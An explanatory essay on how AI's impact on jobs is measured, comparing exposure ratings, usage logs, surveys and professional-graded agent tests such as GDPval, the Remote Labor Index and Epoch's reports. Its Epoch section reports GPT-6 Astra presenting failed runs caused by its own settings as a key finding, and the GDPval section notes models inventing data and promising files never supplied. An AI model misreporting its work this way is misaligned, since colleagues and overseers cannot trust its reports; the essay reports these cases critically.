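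The 94% and 33% figures don't show how much of AI's potential is unused, because the 33% covers only one company's products, leaves out tasks observed fewer than 100 times, and counts a task at half weight when Claude helps a person. Observed exposure would therefore be well below the 2023 ratings even if every programmer used AI all day.

The F term also makes the measure circular as a check on the 2023 ratings. If GPT-4 wrongly gave a task an E0, the measure can't reveal the mistake, however much people use AI for that task. Mouchel and colleagues point out that this gives the 2023 ratings an advantage over any newer index tested against Anthropic's measure. A newer index loses accuracy whenever it gives an E0 to a task with recorded use, which by construction can't happen to the 2023 ratings. The Financial Times reports that GPT-4's old ratings match measured use better than newer models'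 ratings do. It doesn't name the measure, but if it was Anthropic's, some of that match was guaranteed.

The data that Anthropic published before applying this filter are better evidence, and they show that the 2023 ratings clearly identified the kinds of work that people bring to Claude. Tasks that GPT-4 rated E1 make up about 14% of all tasks but account for 68% of Claude use. Tasks rated E0 make up almost half of all tasks but account for 3% of use.

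But Claude's users aren't typical workers. *Who Uses AI?* (Yin and Ogut, 2026) reports that computer and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude but 3.4% of US workers. Yin and Ogut rebuilt Anthropic's measure with data from different products and used each version to estimate the effect of AI on employment. The estimate changed sign when they switched from data on consumer use of Claude to data on business use. When they reweighted the conversations to match the US workforce, the estimate based on Anthropic's measure shrank by 93% and was no longer distinguishable from zero.

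### What workers report

Surveys can include people who don't use AI at all. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 5,000 US adults in each of four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026 for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Workers gave their occupation and saw a list of its ten most important activities from O*NET. They selected the activities they regularly do, then the ones they use generative AI for.

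The researchers compared the answers with several exposure indices, including the 2023 ratings. Exposure explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in AI use across occupations, and between 7% and 44% across tasks, depending on the index.

Clerical and administrative workers have high exposure ratings but use AI relatively little. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have modest technical skills or face privacy and compliance rules. Occupations with low ratings and high use tend to give workers a lot of freedom over how they work. These explanations concern workplaces more than what AI can do, so low use by clerks does not show that the raters were wrong about clerical tasks.

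People who do the same task also differ in whether they use AI for it. For every task in the survey, at most 70% of the workers who do it used AI for it, and the share was above 20% for only two in five tasks. A task's exposure rating is the same for every worker, so it can't explain why one paralegal uses AI to draft a document and another doesn't. Experience with AI seems to be part of the reason. People who had used AI for longer used it for more of their tasks, and workers whose jobs included a task for which AI is popular were more likely to use it for their other tasks.

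The survey also casts doubt on how researchers match chat logs to O*NET tasks. Every pairwise correlation among its results and those from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot is below 0.4. The software that sorts the chats usually has no information on the user's occupation, so it tends to choose generic tasks. In one study, more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations fell under "Edit written materials or documents," a task that O*NET lists only for occupations that together employ 2.4% of workers. A lawyer's request to tighten a contract could fall into that category, even though the actual task is drafting legal documents.

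The survey also has weaknesses. It relies on workers' own accounts, and it counts them as users whether they ask AI for a single sentence or hand over the whole task.

### Delegating to agents

Setting up an agent to do a task repeatedly takes more commitment than asking a chatbot a question. Lee and colleagues looked for evidence of such setups on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They collected about 888,000 work-related "skill" files, which give an agent instructions for a particular kind of job, and used software to measure how closely each file's description resembles each O*NET task statement. An occupation scores high if people have published many skills that resemble its tasks.

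The resulting index matches ratings of what AI could do more closely than it matches Anthropic's measure of use. Lee and colleagues suggest that people go to the trouble of building an agent only when AI can do the work reliably, whereas chatting takes so little effort that people do it whether or not AI is capable of the work.

The index rises with pay among occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but falls with pay among those that require at least a master's degree. Technical capability does not fully explain this fall. The researchers suggest that the work may be hard to specify in advance, or that these workers may have more control over whether to write down what they do.

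A published skill file shows that someone thought a task was worth delegating, but not that the agent did it well or that anyone in the occupation uses the file. People who share files on GitHub are mostly technical early adopters, and one of them could write a skill for reviewing contracts without having practiced law. The closer match with capability ratings may also be due to Anthropic's measure being zero for most tasks, which limits how closely any index can match it.

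### What use can and cannot validate

Use is good evidence that a rater has identified the right kind of work, but much weaker evidence that AI halves the time a task takes, because people also use AI when it saves them a few minutes. Mouchel and colleagues found that their calibrated index rated 24% of the tasks with recorded Claude use E0. Most of these tasks included some drafting or documentation, but that wasn't the main bottleneck. For example, a doctor may use Claude to write up notes even if the examination takes most of the appointment. In such cases, the E0 can be right even though people use AI for the task.

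Use also doesn't show that the result was good. If an analyst at the county library asked a chatbot to summarize the reader survey, the logs would look much the same whether or not the chatbot had confused the two swapped questions. *Working with AI* (2025), a study of 200,000 Copilot conversations, tries to address this with a measure of task success. But a chat log can't show whether the library's director accepted the fact sheet or sent it back. Trying a chatbot takes little effort, so people will keep using AI for some tasks it does badly.

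People also leave AI unused for some tasks that it could do well. GPT-4 rated authorizing drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies as E1. Anthropic had not observed anyone using Claude for this, but Massenkoff and McCrory still think the rating is correct. Legal limits, missing software or the need for a person to check the result could keep use low. People may also use another product, as lawyers do when they rely on specialist legal services.

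Records of use can't settle a disagreement between a high exposure rating and a low score on a performance test, because they don't show whether the AI's work is good enough. Workers in an occupation may use AI heavily but have to correct its poor drafts, or they may hardly use it because their employers haven't approved the software. Measuring the quality of the AI's work requires giving it the task and grading the result.

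## How well do agents do on work that professionals judge?

In three tests, people graded AI systems' output on real professional work, and the scores varied widely. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of office work (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), experts rated the best model's output at least as good as a professional's in nearly half of comparisons. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent of October 2025 matched the professional on 2.5% of projects, and a newer agent has since reached 41.3%. On tasks that Epoch AI took from its own staff's work, no model had met the standard for an employee by November 2026.

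The scores differ partly because the tests count success in different ways. Suppose an agent made the county library's fact sheet with a clean layout and clear charts, but put the two swapped questions under the wrong headings. In GDPval, a survey professional would compare the sheet with an expert's version without knowing who made which, and the agent would succeed if its sheet seemed at least as good overall. Graders for the Remote Labor Index would ask whether a reasonable client would accept the sheet as finished work. Epoch would score the sheet against a list of criteria. If the headings were one of ten items, the agent would score 90%, but Epoch would still conclude that it couldn't hand the task over to the agent.

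### GDPval: office tasks, compared blind

To choose GDPval's tasks, Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, they selected the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings, which gave them 44 occupations that together earn about $3 trillion a year. They counted an occupation as digital if at least 60% of its O*NET tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, were digital. GPT-4o classified each task from a one-sentence description, so the test's coverage depends partly on a language model's classifications.

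People who do these jobs, with 14 years of experience on average, then wrote the tasks based on work they had produced. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files such as spreadsheets, photos or design drawings, and the expert's own finished work. Each task then went through at least three expert reviews, and tasks were revised during this process to make them more realistic. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published scores come from 220 of them, five per occupation. Half of the 220 take an expert five hours or less, and the longest takes 100 hours.

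The researchers collected three deliveries per task from each model and had three graders from the relevant occupation assess each one. Each grader saw the request, the files and two or more unlabeled deliveries, then ranked the deliveries. A comparison took more than an hour on average. The blinding was imperfect because Claude often wrote in the first person, OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name. Graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time, so a single verdict is weak evidence, but each model's score averages almost 2,000 verdicts.

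Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying with 47.6% of its deliverables. That was close to an expert's level but below it, because two equally good experts would each win or tie more than half of their comparisons when a tie counts for both. OpenAI's models had improved steadily, from a win rate of 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5.

Much of Claude's lead came from how its work looked. It was strongest on document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. The best models came close to the experts in government, retail and wholesale trade, but in some other sectors every model scored low. Scores were highest on tasks that take an expert under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer.

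Claude, Gemini and Grok most often lost because they did not fully follow the instructions. Gemini and Grok often promised a file but did not supply it, or ignored the reference data. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. All of the models sometimes made up data or miscalculated.

Work that loses a comparison can still be usable. Patwardhan and colleagues asked a second group of experts to review a sample of tasks that GPT-5 had lost. These experts considered roughly half of the model's deliverables acceptable but weaker than the human's. They preferred the model's version in 23% of cases, about what would be expected given how often graders disagree. They rated about 29% unfit for use, including roughly 3% that they called catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud.

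GPT-5 lost most of its comparisons, but fewer than a fifth of its deliveries were unfit for use, assuming that all those that won or tied were usable. It completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, which take longer and more often require design, video or 3D modeling.

GDPval leaves out work that depends on proprietary software, personal information, unwritten know-how or conversation with other people. Its requests also include the context that a worker would normally have to find, and GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI shortened them.

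Newer models score far higher on OpenAI's public tasks. Mercor, a company that hires professionals to help train and test AI, lists scores for 2026 models on those tasks and on its own held-out extension of them.

| Model | OpenAI's public tasks | Mercor's held-out tasks | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
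| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Fable 5 comes last on the public tasks and first on the held-out ones. Mercor's tasks may be harder, but that alone would not explain the change in rank. OpenAI released the 220 requests and their reference files in 2025, so later models could have been trained on them or on close imitations, and some may have benefited more than others. The held-out scores probably better reflect how a model handles new work. Mercor's leaderboard lists the scores without a grading method, so neither column can safely be compared directly with the 47.6% that experts gave Opus 4.1.

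### The Remote Labor Index: would a client accept it?

To build their test, Mazeika and colleagues posted jobs on Upwork in 43 categories of work, such as 3D animation and presentation design, and asked freelancers to sell them samples of past projects. They recruited 358 people, who had each completed 89 earlier jobs on average, and bought 550 projects for an average of $41 each. After adding some work from other sources and completing several rounds of checking, they had 240 projects in 23 categories.

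Each project has a written brief, a folder of input files and the work the professional delivered. The freelancers supplied all three, so at least one person had been able to finish the job with those materials. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. The averages are higher, at 28.9 hours and about $633, because a few projects took more than 100 hours.

The selection rules probably raise the score in some ways and lower it in others. Leaving out work that involves clients or teammates makes the test easier for agents. But the researchers also excluded back-end programming, because graders could not easily inspect it in a web browser, and coding is among the things agents do best.

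The researchers first tried to grade with a rubric for each project. They found that a delivery could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards, especially in design. Graders now judge the delivery as a whole. They read the brief, open the files and compare the agent's work with the professional's, which serves as the reference, so the comparison is not blind. Then they choose one of three verdicts:

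1. A reasonable client would not accept the agent's work.
2. The agent's work meets the brief as well as the professional's does, and a client would accept it.
3. The agent's work would be acceptable and is better overall than the professional's.

The second and third verdicts count toward the automation rate. Three people graded each delivery, and the majority decided the verdict. The graders had up to 20 minutes and took 11.4 minutes on average, far less time than GDPval's graders took.

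Graders agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it seems, because almost all deliveries failed. Two graders who each rejected 97% of deliveries at random would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues partly addressed this by auditing every delivery that graders had marked as successful. They expect agreement to fall as agents' work becomes harder to assess, and suggest using more experienced graders and giving them more time.

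#### Why agents failed in 2025

The best agent in October 2025 was Manus, a commercial product, which completed six projects successfully. These were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so they were cheaper than the average project.

Many of the failures were basic. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the graders' written reasons from about 400 evaluations and found poor quality in 45.6% of deliveries, missing or incomplete work in 35.7%, corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%, and inconsistencies between files in 14.8%. A delivery could have several faults. For example, an agent might send an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. Others delivered childlike drawings made of simple shapes, or several views of a house whose appearance changed between pictures.

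Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of these failures to agents' inability to check and fix their own work, particularly in architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking at the work or trying it out. For example, a person who plays an eight-second video can tell immediately that something is wrong.

Agents succeeded mostly at audio and image work, writing reports, collecting data from the web and coding interactive charts. For example, they could separate a singer's voice from the accompaniment or join a voice-over to intro and outro music.

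Because so few projects passed, the researchers also had graders compare agents' deliveries and say which came closer to an acceptable result. They turned these comparisons into Elo scores, a rating system used in chess, and set the human professionals at 1,000. Manus scored 509, and the weakest agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 411. Newer models generally did better than older ones, so the researchers could see progress even though agents completed few projects acceptably.

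#### From six projects to 99

The finished work followed within about a year. The table converts each published automation rate into a number of projects, assuming the rate covers all 240.

| Model | Published | Automation rate | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before July 2026 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
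| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | By November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The last two figures come from Anthropic and the others from the test's developers. The website Human Progress, in an excerpt from the Center for AI Safety's July post, gives Fable 5 a score of 16.1%, while the center's own page gives 15.8%. The two scores differ by less than one project.

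The July deliveries were much better than corrupt files, but many still failed on closer inspection. For the bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a malformed shape with no surface textures. Only a grader who opened the model would have caught this, which is one reason the Center for AI Safety still relies on human graders. Another client wanted a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company and provided only a recorded voice-over. The newer models' animations were smoother and matched the audio better, but the center concluded that even Fable 5's version was not finished work.

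In July, agents did about as well on projects that had taken the professional a long time as on short ones, or slightly better. The center explains that agents still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game, but can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. On GDPval in 2025, by contrast, scores fell as tasks got longer. Office tasks may be similar enough for length to indicate difficulty, whereas music transcription and programming have little in common. How long a freelance job takes a person is a poor predictor of whether an agent can do it.

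### How much of the July rise came from the scaffold?

Opus 4.6 scored 4.17% and Fable 5 scored 15.8%, but the scaffold changed as well as the model. The center reports that its critic agent improves results and lets agents produce better work when more money is spent, though it has not yet studied the effect of cost in detail.

Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 both worked in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with the same desktop and the same kind of critic, but Fable 5 completed 18 more projects. Fable 5's larger budget mainly offset its higher price, so the better model probably accounts for most of the difference.

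The scaffold's effect should appear mainly in the gap between the two Opus models. Opus 4.6 completed 10 projects in an older scaffold, Claude Cowork, and Opus 4.8 completed 20 in the new one. If Opus 4.8 were no more capable than Opus 4.6, the new conditions would account for all 10 additional projects, a little over a third of the total rise of 28.

Since Opus 4.8 is presumably the better model, the true share could be smaller. It could also be larger, because a critic may help a strong model that can act on criticism more than it helps a weak one. The center could test this by running Opus 4.6 under the July conditions, or Fable 5 without the critic.

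GDPval provides a cleaner experiment, because Patwardhan and colleagues kept the model fixed. They wrote a general prompt telling GPT-5 to turn its documents into images, look at every page and fix any errors before submitting them. The share of runs in which the agent inspected its work this way rose from 15% to 97%. Stray black squares, which had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, disappeared. The share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%.

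GPT-5's win rate rose by 5 percentage points with the new prompt. The researchers also improved the scaffold by letting the agent fetch material from the web and by generating four versions of each deliverable. Another copy of GPT-5 then picked the best version. In separate runs, GPT-5 and the older model o3 both did better when they reasoned for longer.

A five-point gain is worthwhile for a page of instructions that mostly tell the agent to check its work. The instructions also address the weakness that Mazeika and colleagues had identified in freelance projects, so the center's critic plausibly helped for the same reason. But no prompt has produced a gain close to the sixfold increase in the Remote Labor Index between October 2025 and July 2026. GPT-5 had earlier scored 1.7% and 0.8% in two different scaffolds, which suggests that a weak model stays near the bottom of this test with either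 one.

Fable 5.2's lower price may also explain part of the jump from 17.9% to 41.3%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, notes that Fable 5.2 is considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1 and works faster. If Anthropic ran both models under the same dollar limit, the newer one could have done more work and revision before reaching it. The lower price probably doesn't explain most of the 56-project gain, given how much of the July rise appears to come from the models.

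Mowshowitz also says Fable 5.2 is hardly better than Claude Opus 5.5 for everyday purposes and worth using mainly for long, complex or difficult tasks. If this one experienced user's impression is right, people who use AI for short requests might barely notice an improvement that more than doubled a score on freelance projects.

### The Epoch Automation Reports: would an employer accept it?

Epoch AI's test is much smaller than the other two and uses tasks that the organization regularly needs done. It grew out of Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, in which the researcher Anson Ho gave agents three tasks that people at Epoch had done, most of them close to Ho's own work. The agents failed all three, but Ho predicted that they would succeed by the end of the decade.

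For the October 2026 round, as Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe it, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas:

- graphic design
- short research reports
- interactive data tools
- research on AI data centers
- the design of research projects

Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help. It therefore had to find some of the information that a GDPval request would have included.

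Epoch scored the results against the criteria it applies to its employees, with 100% meaning that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues write that if an employee had submitted any of this work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision.

They also warn against reading 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation, because the models may have met the easier criteria and missed the harder ones. In research design, for example, models could suggest promising directions but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

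One of the failures would have been easy to miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A colleague who read only the write-up would have been misled. Finding the mistake requires checking how the experiment worked, and a busy manager may not do that when the report reads well.

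The design task went wrong more visibly. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic. The model produced a chart cluttered with too much information, while one of Epoch's designers made a simple one from the same assignment. Such a chart can fail as a whole even if every element is correct, which is the problem that led Mazeika and colleagues to give up on rubrics. Epoch's list of criteria is better for recording what needs fixing than for measuring how close the work is to being usable.

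Epoch removed a basic chart-making exercise from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate this step in their daily work. Removing it makes sense for a test of what AI can't yet do, but it also lowers the average score. If Epoch keeps dropping tasks once models can do them, its scores could stay at 65% for years while AI takes over more of the organization's work. A count of the dropped tasks would be at least as informative as the average score.

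Epoch repeated the exercise the following month with newer models, in a report dated November 17 in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Hong tested six models, and none met the standard. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure that combines results from many benchmarks.

Fable 5.2 also completed 41.3% of the freelance projects. The two results are compatible, since an employee whose work was acceptable only two times out of five would probably lose the job. They also come from very different samples. Eleven tasks at a single research organization can't show how AI would do in an accounting firm, and models that fail at Epoch's graphics might pass at a company with less demanding designers. The test's advantage is that the people who set the standard know exactly what the work is for and can tell whether they would really hand it over,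 as they did with the basic charts.

### What the three tests agree on

Agents do better when the assignment leaves less for them to decide. Epoch's results show this most clearly. The leading models were strongest in coding and data analysis, where the goal was well defined, and weaker when they had to use judgment or infer a style from examples. Mantell and Stewart add that open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks. GDPval also fits this pattern, since its requests are unusually complete and its scores are the highest of the three.

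The Remote Labor Index results only partly fit the idea that agents do better on precisely specified work. Agents succeeded at separating vocals from a recording, which is a precise assignment, but also at making logos and advertisements, where a client usually leaves a lot to the designer. Mazeika and colleagues suggest instead that agents succeed where the difficulty lies mainly in processing text or creating images, the most developed skills of current models.

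These explanations are hard to separate. Programming problems tend to have clear goals, but developers can also easily check answers automatically and train models on the results. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's learnability index is partly meant to capture this. Measuring how much an assignment's wording matters would require changing the wording while keeping the work the same. OpenAI did this for one model by shortening the requests, and the model's scores fell.

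Agents are also improving quickly on all the tests, although Epoch's evidence comes mainly from the chart task that it dropped. Progress has been sharpest and least even on the Remote Labor Index, where the best score rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year and then more than doubled with a single release.

An all-or-nothing standard can produce sudden rises like this. Suppose a project has ten parts that must all be acceptable, and an agent gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete about 3% of such projects. If its success rate on each part rises to 92%, it will complete about 43%. The rate for each part has risen by less than a third, but the automation rate has risen about fifteenfold. Real projects don't divide so cleanly, and one weakness can spoil several parts at once. Even so, the example shows why a score of 2.5% was poor evidence that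 agents were years away from doing the work, and why Hong and colleagues expect more of Epoch's tasks to follow the basic charts once models get past the last few faults.

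## What happens when the tasks rated as exposed are tested?

The closest thing to a direct test of exposure ratings is *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from MIT's FutureTech research group. The group had GPT-4 pick out the O*NET tasks that a language model could speed up, gave instances of those tasks to 41 models, and had people with experience of the work grade the answers. The graders considered 60% of the answers usable without edits and most of the others useful after some editing. So AI could usually help with the tasks that GPT-4 picked, but it often could not finish them alone.

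Trials that time people working with and without AI test something closer to what raters judge, but their results are less clear. In early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced programmers down. Later trials suggest that AI saves time, but they do not establish that it halves the time most tasks take.

### From a task statement to a graded answer

For each of 18,786 O*NET tasks, GPT-4 estimated how much time a text-only model would save a worker of average skill at equal quality, choosing one of five bands from "10% or less" to "more than 75%." Mertens and colleagues kept the 11,768 tasks (62.6%) rated above the lowest band. Their cutoff is far lower than the 50% saving that the 2023 rubric requires for an E1. In 2023, GPT-4 estimated that a chatbot alone would halve the time for only about 14% of tasks, so most of the tasks in this test probably would not have earned an E1.

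GPT-5 then wrote six instances of each task, each no longer than about 150 words. It also checked that a model could answer in text, that the request contained all the necessary information, and that the instance covered a meaningful part of the task. One O*NET statement reads "Prepare checks that itemize and total meal costs and sales taxes." In GPT-5's version, a restaurant's payment system has just failed, and the server must write three checks for a table of five. Appetizers are half price, the nachos are free, one guest has a gift card, and food and alcohol have different tax rates. One model charged two of the checks $6 each for half a plate of calamari, when the whole plate cost $6, so each total was $3.24 too high. Another model got all three checks right.

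The graders, recruited through the survey platform Prolific, were people in the United States with at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each chose a task from their own occupation and confirmed that the instance was realistic and representative. They then scored answers from five models, without being told that AI had written them. Between September 2025 and July 2026 they gave 60,845 scores, covering 12,078 instances of 6,648 tasks.

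The scores run from 1 to 9, according to how a hypothetical manager would view the answer.

| Score | Meaning | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Not useful; needs substantial or complete rework | At most about 10% |
| 4–6 | Useful, but a person must edit it | At least about 30% |
| 7 | Usable as delivered, minimally sufficient | 10.3% |
| 8 | Usable as delivered, as good as an average worker's | 22.7% |
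| 9 | Usable as delivered, better than an average worker's | 27.0% |

The last three rows add up to the 60% that graders would use unedited, and the last two add up to the 49.7% that were at least as good as an average worker's. The shares in the first two rows are bounds derived from the paper's summary statistics, where the tenth-percentile score is 4.

An answer that scores 5 fails as automation but may still save the worker time, and GPT-4 had predicted only time savings. About nine in ten answers were at least useful with edits, so the screen seems to have worked. But nobody timed the editing, and a draft that needs heavy editing could easily save less than 10% of the time, or none.

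### Why repair work scored higher than legal work

Success rates differed considerably between O*NET's families of occupations, and their order looks reversed compared with the 2023 exposure ratings. Mertens and colleagues do not compare their results with those ratings, so the right-hand column below uses what other studies have reported about them. Most entries in that column describe a single occupation or example and can't represent a whole family.

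| Job family | Usable without edits | The 2023 ratings of related work |
|---|---|---|
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | Repairing products is one of the rubric's examples of no exposure |
| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | General pediatricians score 0.48 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 94% of the family's tasks are exposed |
| Life, physical and social science | 54.8% | Survey researchers have the human raters' highest beta, 0.84 |
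| Legal | 49.8% | Paralegals score 0.53 |

The screening explains most of this apparent reversal. It removed a mechanic's main work, such as replacing a worn bearing, because a text-only model cannot save time on it. It left only the paperwork around the repair, such as writing up an inspection or estimating a cost. Legal work is mostly reading and writing, so presumably much more of it passed the screen, including the difficult parts.

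Suppose a mechanic and a lawyer each have 20 tasks, and four of the mechanic's and 18 of the lawyer's can be done in text. At the success rates in the table, AI would produce usable work for about three of the mechanic's tasks and nine of the lawyer's. The lawyer's job is then far more exposed, even though AI succeeds more often on the mechanic's text tasks.

The headline figure of 60% needs the same adjustment. If it held for every task that passed the screen, and AI could do none of the others, models could produce usable text for about 38% of all O*NET tasks. This falls well short of showing that AI can do 60% of work, because the text may cover only part of a task and tasks take up different amounts of a worker's time.

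Other differences between the families probably matter too. Graders estimated that the computer and mathematical instances would take a person 20 hours on average, compared with five for the repair instances. Success falls a little as tasks get longer, but by the paper's estimate this would explain only about four points of the 13-point gap between those two families. Graders in different occupations may have different standards. A lawyer may read a legal argument more critically than a mechanic reads a cost estimate, and since each occupation graded only its own work, the study can't separate strict graders from hard tasks. The legal figure is based on only 120 instances. The gap between legal and repair work is too wide to be chance, but differences of a point or two between other families mean little.

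### How strict were the graders?

The 60% is an average over very different models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 but also GPT-3.5 and a version of Llama 2 with only 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). One would expect their scores to differ widely.

Larger and smaller models did not differ by much. For an instance of median length, 2.75 hours, the paper's estimates imply that graders accepted about 64% of answers from models with more than 100 billion parameters and about 56% from smaller ones. In GDPval, by contrast, OpenAI's experts rated GPT-5's work a win or a tie about three times as often as GPT-4o's. Many of the MIT instances may have been easy enough for a small model. The graders may also have missed errors, since a restaurant check that charges for the calamari twice can look correct until someone redoes the sums.

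Mertens and colleagues discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, because graders had failed attention checks, given repetitive scores or hurried through the pages. Among the remaining graders, those who had passed every attention check reported a larger improvement from older to newer models than those who had failed one, apparently because careful graders noticed more. But the two groups accepted almost the same share of answers overall, so this kind of carelessness does not seem to have inflated the 60%.

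A rough comparison with OpenAI's GDPval gives no clear sign that the MIT study's graders were more lenient than OpenAI's. More than four-fifths of GPT-5's deliverables in GDPval were apparently fit for use. In the MIT study, the best models of mid-2025 produced usable answers for just over 70% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half.

### What a written answer can test

Every instance had to fit in a short prompt, and every answer had to be text of no more than 700 words. For some tasks, these limits changed what the model had to do. O*NET lists helping students with coursework outside class as a teaching task. In one instance, a student with dyslexia has a literary analysis due the next day, and the model must outline how it would run a 30-minute video call with the student. A good outline shows that AI can plan the session, but the O*NET task is to teach the student.

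Another instance required a presentation of 10 to 12 slides, but the models could return only text. A third, which would take a person about a week, required a nine-month program to develop future managers at a manufacturing company. A model may well write 700 sensible words about such a program, and a grader may well accept them, but a week's work would normally produce more. Mertens and colleagues point out that 84% of the answers were under 600 words, so the models rarely ran into the limit, but that does not show that the full job would fit within it.

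The county library's fact sheet could not have appeared in this test in its original form, because a spreadsheet of 2,140 responses does not fit in 150 words. GPT-5 would have had to supply a few finished results and request a summary. That would remove the cleaning and tabulation, where the two swapped questions cause trouble. The researchers acknowledge that they excluded work involving opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people.

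The models are also out of date. The newest came out in August 2025, more than a year before Claude Fable 5.2. On tasks of an hour and a half, the success rate of the leading models rose from about 60% in spring 2024 to just over 70% in summer 2025. Extending the paper's trend gives about 80% for late 2026. The researchers project success rates of 88% to 97% for most of their tasks by 2030, which they regard as an upper bound because it assumes that progress does not slow down. But even the latest models fell short of Epoch's standard when Hong tested them.

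### Agents that have to operate software

Somerstep and colleagues tested some of what the MIT study left out. They matched O*NET tasks with connectors that let an AI model operate other programs, such as a personnel database or an exam system. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, then wrote almost 5,000 workplace requests covering 130 tasks in nine occupations. Each request has an answer key listing the calls an agent should make to those programs. The researchers chose occupations that appeared often in chat logs and had enough matching software, and did not consider their exposure ratings.

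In one request, a human resources specialist asks an agent to set up a test of an employee's programming skills. The agent must find the employee's record, check that she has a day of training leave left, write a Python question, build a quiz from it, schedule the exam for February 15 and return the link.

Kimi K2.5 also attempted the requests. It made about 60% of the required calls correctly. It did better at choosing the right steps in the right order, averaging 4.08 out of 5, and scored 3.7 out of 5 for basing its statements on what the software had returned. Few attempts scored well on every measure. On the programming test, an agent like this would probably know to check the leave balance before booking the exam, but might enter the wrong date or employee number. When requests involved more tools, its calls were less accurate, but its overall plans were hardly worse.

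The researchers also ran about 3,200 attempts at versions of the requests with up to three details missing, such as a job title or an interview time. A simulated user could supply these details if asked. The agent most often asked for only some of the missing details, and then frequently completed the workflow anyway. Having a user to talk to improved the workflow scores but made the individual calls less accurate. A person who checked only that the steps looked right would miss many of these errors.

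These scores are hard to interpret because AI was involved at every stage. Kimi wrote the requests, carried them out, and simulated both the software and the user, and a language model graded the results. If Kimi is wrong about what a human resources specialist does, the request, the answer key and the agent's work could all contain the same mistake, and the mistake would not lower the score. An agent may also lose marks for using an equally good method that differs from the answer key.

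Simulated software also works more reliably than real software. The researchers found 1,520 of these connectors in a public directory but could connect to only 627. About a third of the 8,233 tools they tried through those connectors returned proper results. The 60% would probably have been lower with real software, though stronger agents than Kimi K2.5 might do better. The study gives good reason to think that agents' plans are more reliable than the details, but its percentages are weak evidence of how much of these nine occupations AI can do.

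### Does AI actually save the time?

None of these graders measured time, but exposure ratings predict the time saved when a person is in charge. To measure that, researchers have to run a trial that randomly assigns who may use AI, or on which tasks.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran between February and June 2025. METR recruited 16 programmers to do 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. For each task, a random draw decided whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

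The programmers predicted that AI would reduce their time by 24%, and afterwards estimated that it had saved them 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, they expected to need 76 minutes, believed they had needed 80, and actually needed 119. Under the 2023 rubric, the task would count as exposed only if AI cut the time to 50 minutes or less.

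This result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of AI, because the tools are much better and the programmers knew their projects unusually well. It is still important as a test of how well people judge AI's effect on work. The programmers did this work for a living and had the actual tasks in front of them, which is far more information than a rater gets from an O*NET sentence, yet they predicted the wrong direction of the effect. They still had the direction wrong after doing the tasks, so a rater's experience of using AI may not do much to prevent the same mistake.

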